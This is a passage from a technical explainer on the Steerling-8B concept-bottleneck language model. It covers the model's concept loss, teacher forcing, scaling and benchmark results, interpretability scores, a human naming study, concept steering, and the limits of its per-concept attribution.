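1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64

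If the label is "yes", the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.45. Raising any of the three activations lowers the loss. The gradient on each token's unsquashed value is proportional to the token's activation, so it is five times as large for the third token as for the first. The rule therefore tends to strengthen whichever token already has the highest football activation.

It doesn't force the model to find the right token, or any particular one. A hundred blanked-out tokens with activations of only 0.01 each would give a chunk value of 0.63, almost the same as in the example. The labels are also more reliable about which concepts a chunk contains than about which it lacks, but the loss counts every unlabelled concept as absent, so it penalizes the model for detecting a concept that the labelling model missed.

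### Teacher forcing

Early in training, the predicted concepts are mostly wrong, and an output layer that had to use them would learn little. The training program therefore often replaces k̂ with the vector that the true labels would give, and û with the remainder of h. Madsen and colleagues call this teacher forcing, a term also used for feeding a network the correct earlier steps of an algorithm. The two substitutes add up to h, so at first the output layer learns much as it would in an ordinary model.

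The substitution also limits leakage. While the labels supply k̂, the language modelling loss can't reward the supervised activations for carrying anything else. The independent training of Koh and colleagues uses the same idea, but here the protection weakens as training proceeds. The chance of each substitution falls from 100% to 50% during the main training run on 1.2 trillion tokens. It reaches zero in mid-training, a shorter run on another 150 billion tokens, because the model won't have labels when it is in use.

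In the last third of the main run, the independence loss rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the weaker teacher forcing and partly to a schedule that was by then blanking out most of the text. For mid-training, they returned to a milder schedule and added a penalty on covariance between k̂ and the residual. They also dropped the residual 30% of the time instead of 10%, and allowed at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts to contribute at each position.

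### Scaling and benchmark results

The measurements of Steerling-8B described here are the developer's own. To test whether the concept module limits a model's performance as it grows, Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion and left-to-right models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing. With the best choice of model size, ten times as much computing lowered the loss of the left-to-right models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For the diffusion models, the reductions were 11% and 15%.

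The concept list is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters of a model with 10 million but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The smallest models with concepts therefore start with a handicap that shrinks as they grow, which can make the module appear to speed up learning when it doesn't. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability carries a small, fixed penalty. Their data suggest that the penalty doesn't grow over the range they tested, but provide little evidence about much larger models. For diffusion models with concepts, the 90% interval for the loss they would reach with unlimited computing runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, whose actual loss was 2.72.

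On seven standard benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, none of them recent, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues describe the base model's performance as within about 10% of models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The gap widened after they trained the model to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average for five similar models.

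These gaps don't measure how much the concepts alone reduce performance, because the other models also differ in data, training and, in most cases, basic design. For example, Steerling-8B's training text contained little mathematics or code, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 14% to 44% when mid-training added more. Ismail and colleagues' earlier comparison isolates the concepts' effect better, because they trained three sizes of each kind of model on the same data, with and without the module. They found only small differences in average accuracy.

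### What the interpretability scores measure

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four scores for the concepts themselves, and all four improved as computing power increased in the small models. The table gives three of them for successive versions of Steerling-8B.

| | After the main run | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
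| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between vectors and names, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept contribution is the share of the output scores that comes from supervised and discovered concepts. After mid-training it was 87.6%, with the remaining 12.4% coming from the residual. Instruction training raised the concept contribution slightly but almost doubled the independence loss, so the version that people would talk to had the most overlap between its named and unnamed parts.

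The remaining score, the concept loss, was 0.002 for all three versions. This is weak evidence that the model detects the right concepts, because the loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In a test of the labelling model, chunks received about eight labels each. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

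The match between vectors and names is more informative. The output layer can convert a concept's vector into the tokens it favours most, and a language model rated how well those tokens fit the concept's name and description. No loss in the main run directly trained the vectors to favour matching tokens, so an average rating close to 4 suggests that most of the vectors have an effect that fits their names.

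Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) uses the same conversion to name the discovered concepts. One favours British spellings, another covers words for "you" in six languages, and a third responds to broken characters. Coherence scores were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 for discovered concepts and between 0.35 and 0.45 for supervised ones. The company names the discovered concepts after training, as researchers do with any finished network, so nothing outside the model makes a discovered concept match its name.

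### The human study

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the supervised concepts. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with its label, compared with all chunks. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from these lists, without seeing the original names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline case in 27% and no clear concept in 17%.

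In the second part, eight people rated how well names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names from the first group of people averaged 3.50. The names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less, depending on how the team had chosen them, so the raters were not just approving anything that sounded plausible.

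This is good evidence that the vocabulary makes sense to people. But the word lists came from labelled text and the study never involved Steerling-8B, so it provides no evidence about the model's activations. The unit for a well-named concept could still respond to something else.

### Steering

If the concept vectors work as intended, adding one to the hidden states should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts, adding the vector in several of the model's layers below the concept module. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for fluency. The last column combines the two averages in a way that penalizes a low score on either.

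| Method | Concept | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than a prompt did, but made the text worse. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't process injected vectors well because its training had never included them. They therefore added short phases of training with injected vectors to mid-training, using two extra losses. One trained a concept's unit to activate when the program injected its vector, and the other trained the model to make words typical of the concept more likely in its output.

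After mid-training, steering scored about as well as prompting had on the earlier version. In a shorter test that isolated the practice phases, the combined score rose from 1.088 to 1.189, and benchmark scores barely changed. Engineers can therefore control the model without a prompt. But because the model learned in training to respond to injected vectors, its response doesn't show that the same concepts guide its ordinary writing.

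### Readable concepts that do nothing

Steerling-8B's unit for "football" could be readable but have no effect on the output. This would happen if it activated on every text about football, but the model predicted its words using only the discovered concepts and the residual.

The high concept contribution doesn't rule this out. It combines supervised and discovered concepts, so the supervised ones could account for only a little of the 87.6%. It also adds absolute values, ignoring sign. If the supervised concepts raise a token's score by 4, the discovered ones lower it by 4 and the residual raises it by 1, the concept contribution is 8/9, or 89%, even though the concepts cancel out and the whole net effect comes from the residual.

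Madsen and colleagues have a better reply than this average, which is that people can check each concept in each prediction. The output layer is linear, so the score of a token y is exactly

ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Here k and u are activations, K and U are the concepts' vectors, and W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token. If "football" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector raises the score of "goal" by 2.5 per unit of activation, the concept contributes 2.0 to that score. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by exactly 2.0, provided the program keeps the other terms fixed. If it recomputed the residual, the residual would absorb the change and the output would stay the same. Anyone could see that a concept was unused because its contribution would be close to zero.

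This answers the objection for the last step of the computation, but the sum would be just as exact if engineers picked 33,732 random vectors, gave them arbitrary activations and put the remainder in ε. Only the labels and tests of the unit can justify calling a contribution "football". Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but its name would leave out the gender information.

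The sum also doesn't explain the activations it starts from. The model's ordinary layers all come before the concept module and compute h in the usual unlabelled way. By the time "football" reaches 0.8, those layers may already have selected the word "goal", and the concept may be active because that word is coming. Removing the concept's contribution would still make "goal" less likely, but in that case football wasn't the reason the model chose the word. The model can also estimate which words in a prompt affected an output by moving each word's vector in small steps from a blank to its actual value and adding up the effects. This may show that "stadium" mattered, but not what the layers did with it.

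The steering tests suggest that the layers below the module don't always represent a concept the way the module does. After the main run, about a third of the concepts never became active when the team injected the concept's own vector into those layers, at any strength. So the vector through which a concept affects the output often didn't represent that concept in the rest of the model. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers specific questions about an output and doesn't make the whole model understandable.
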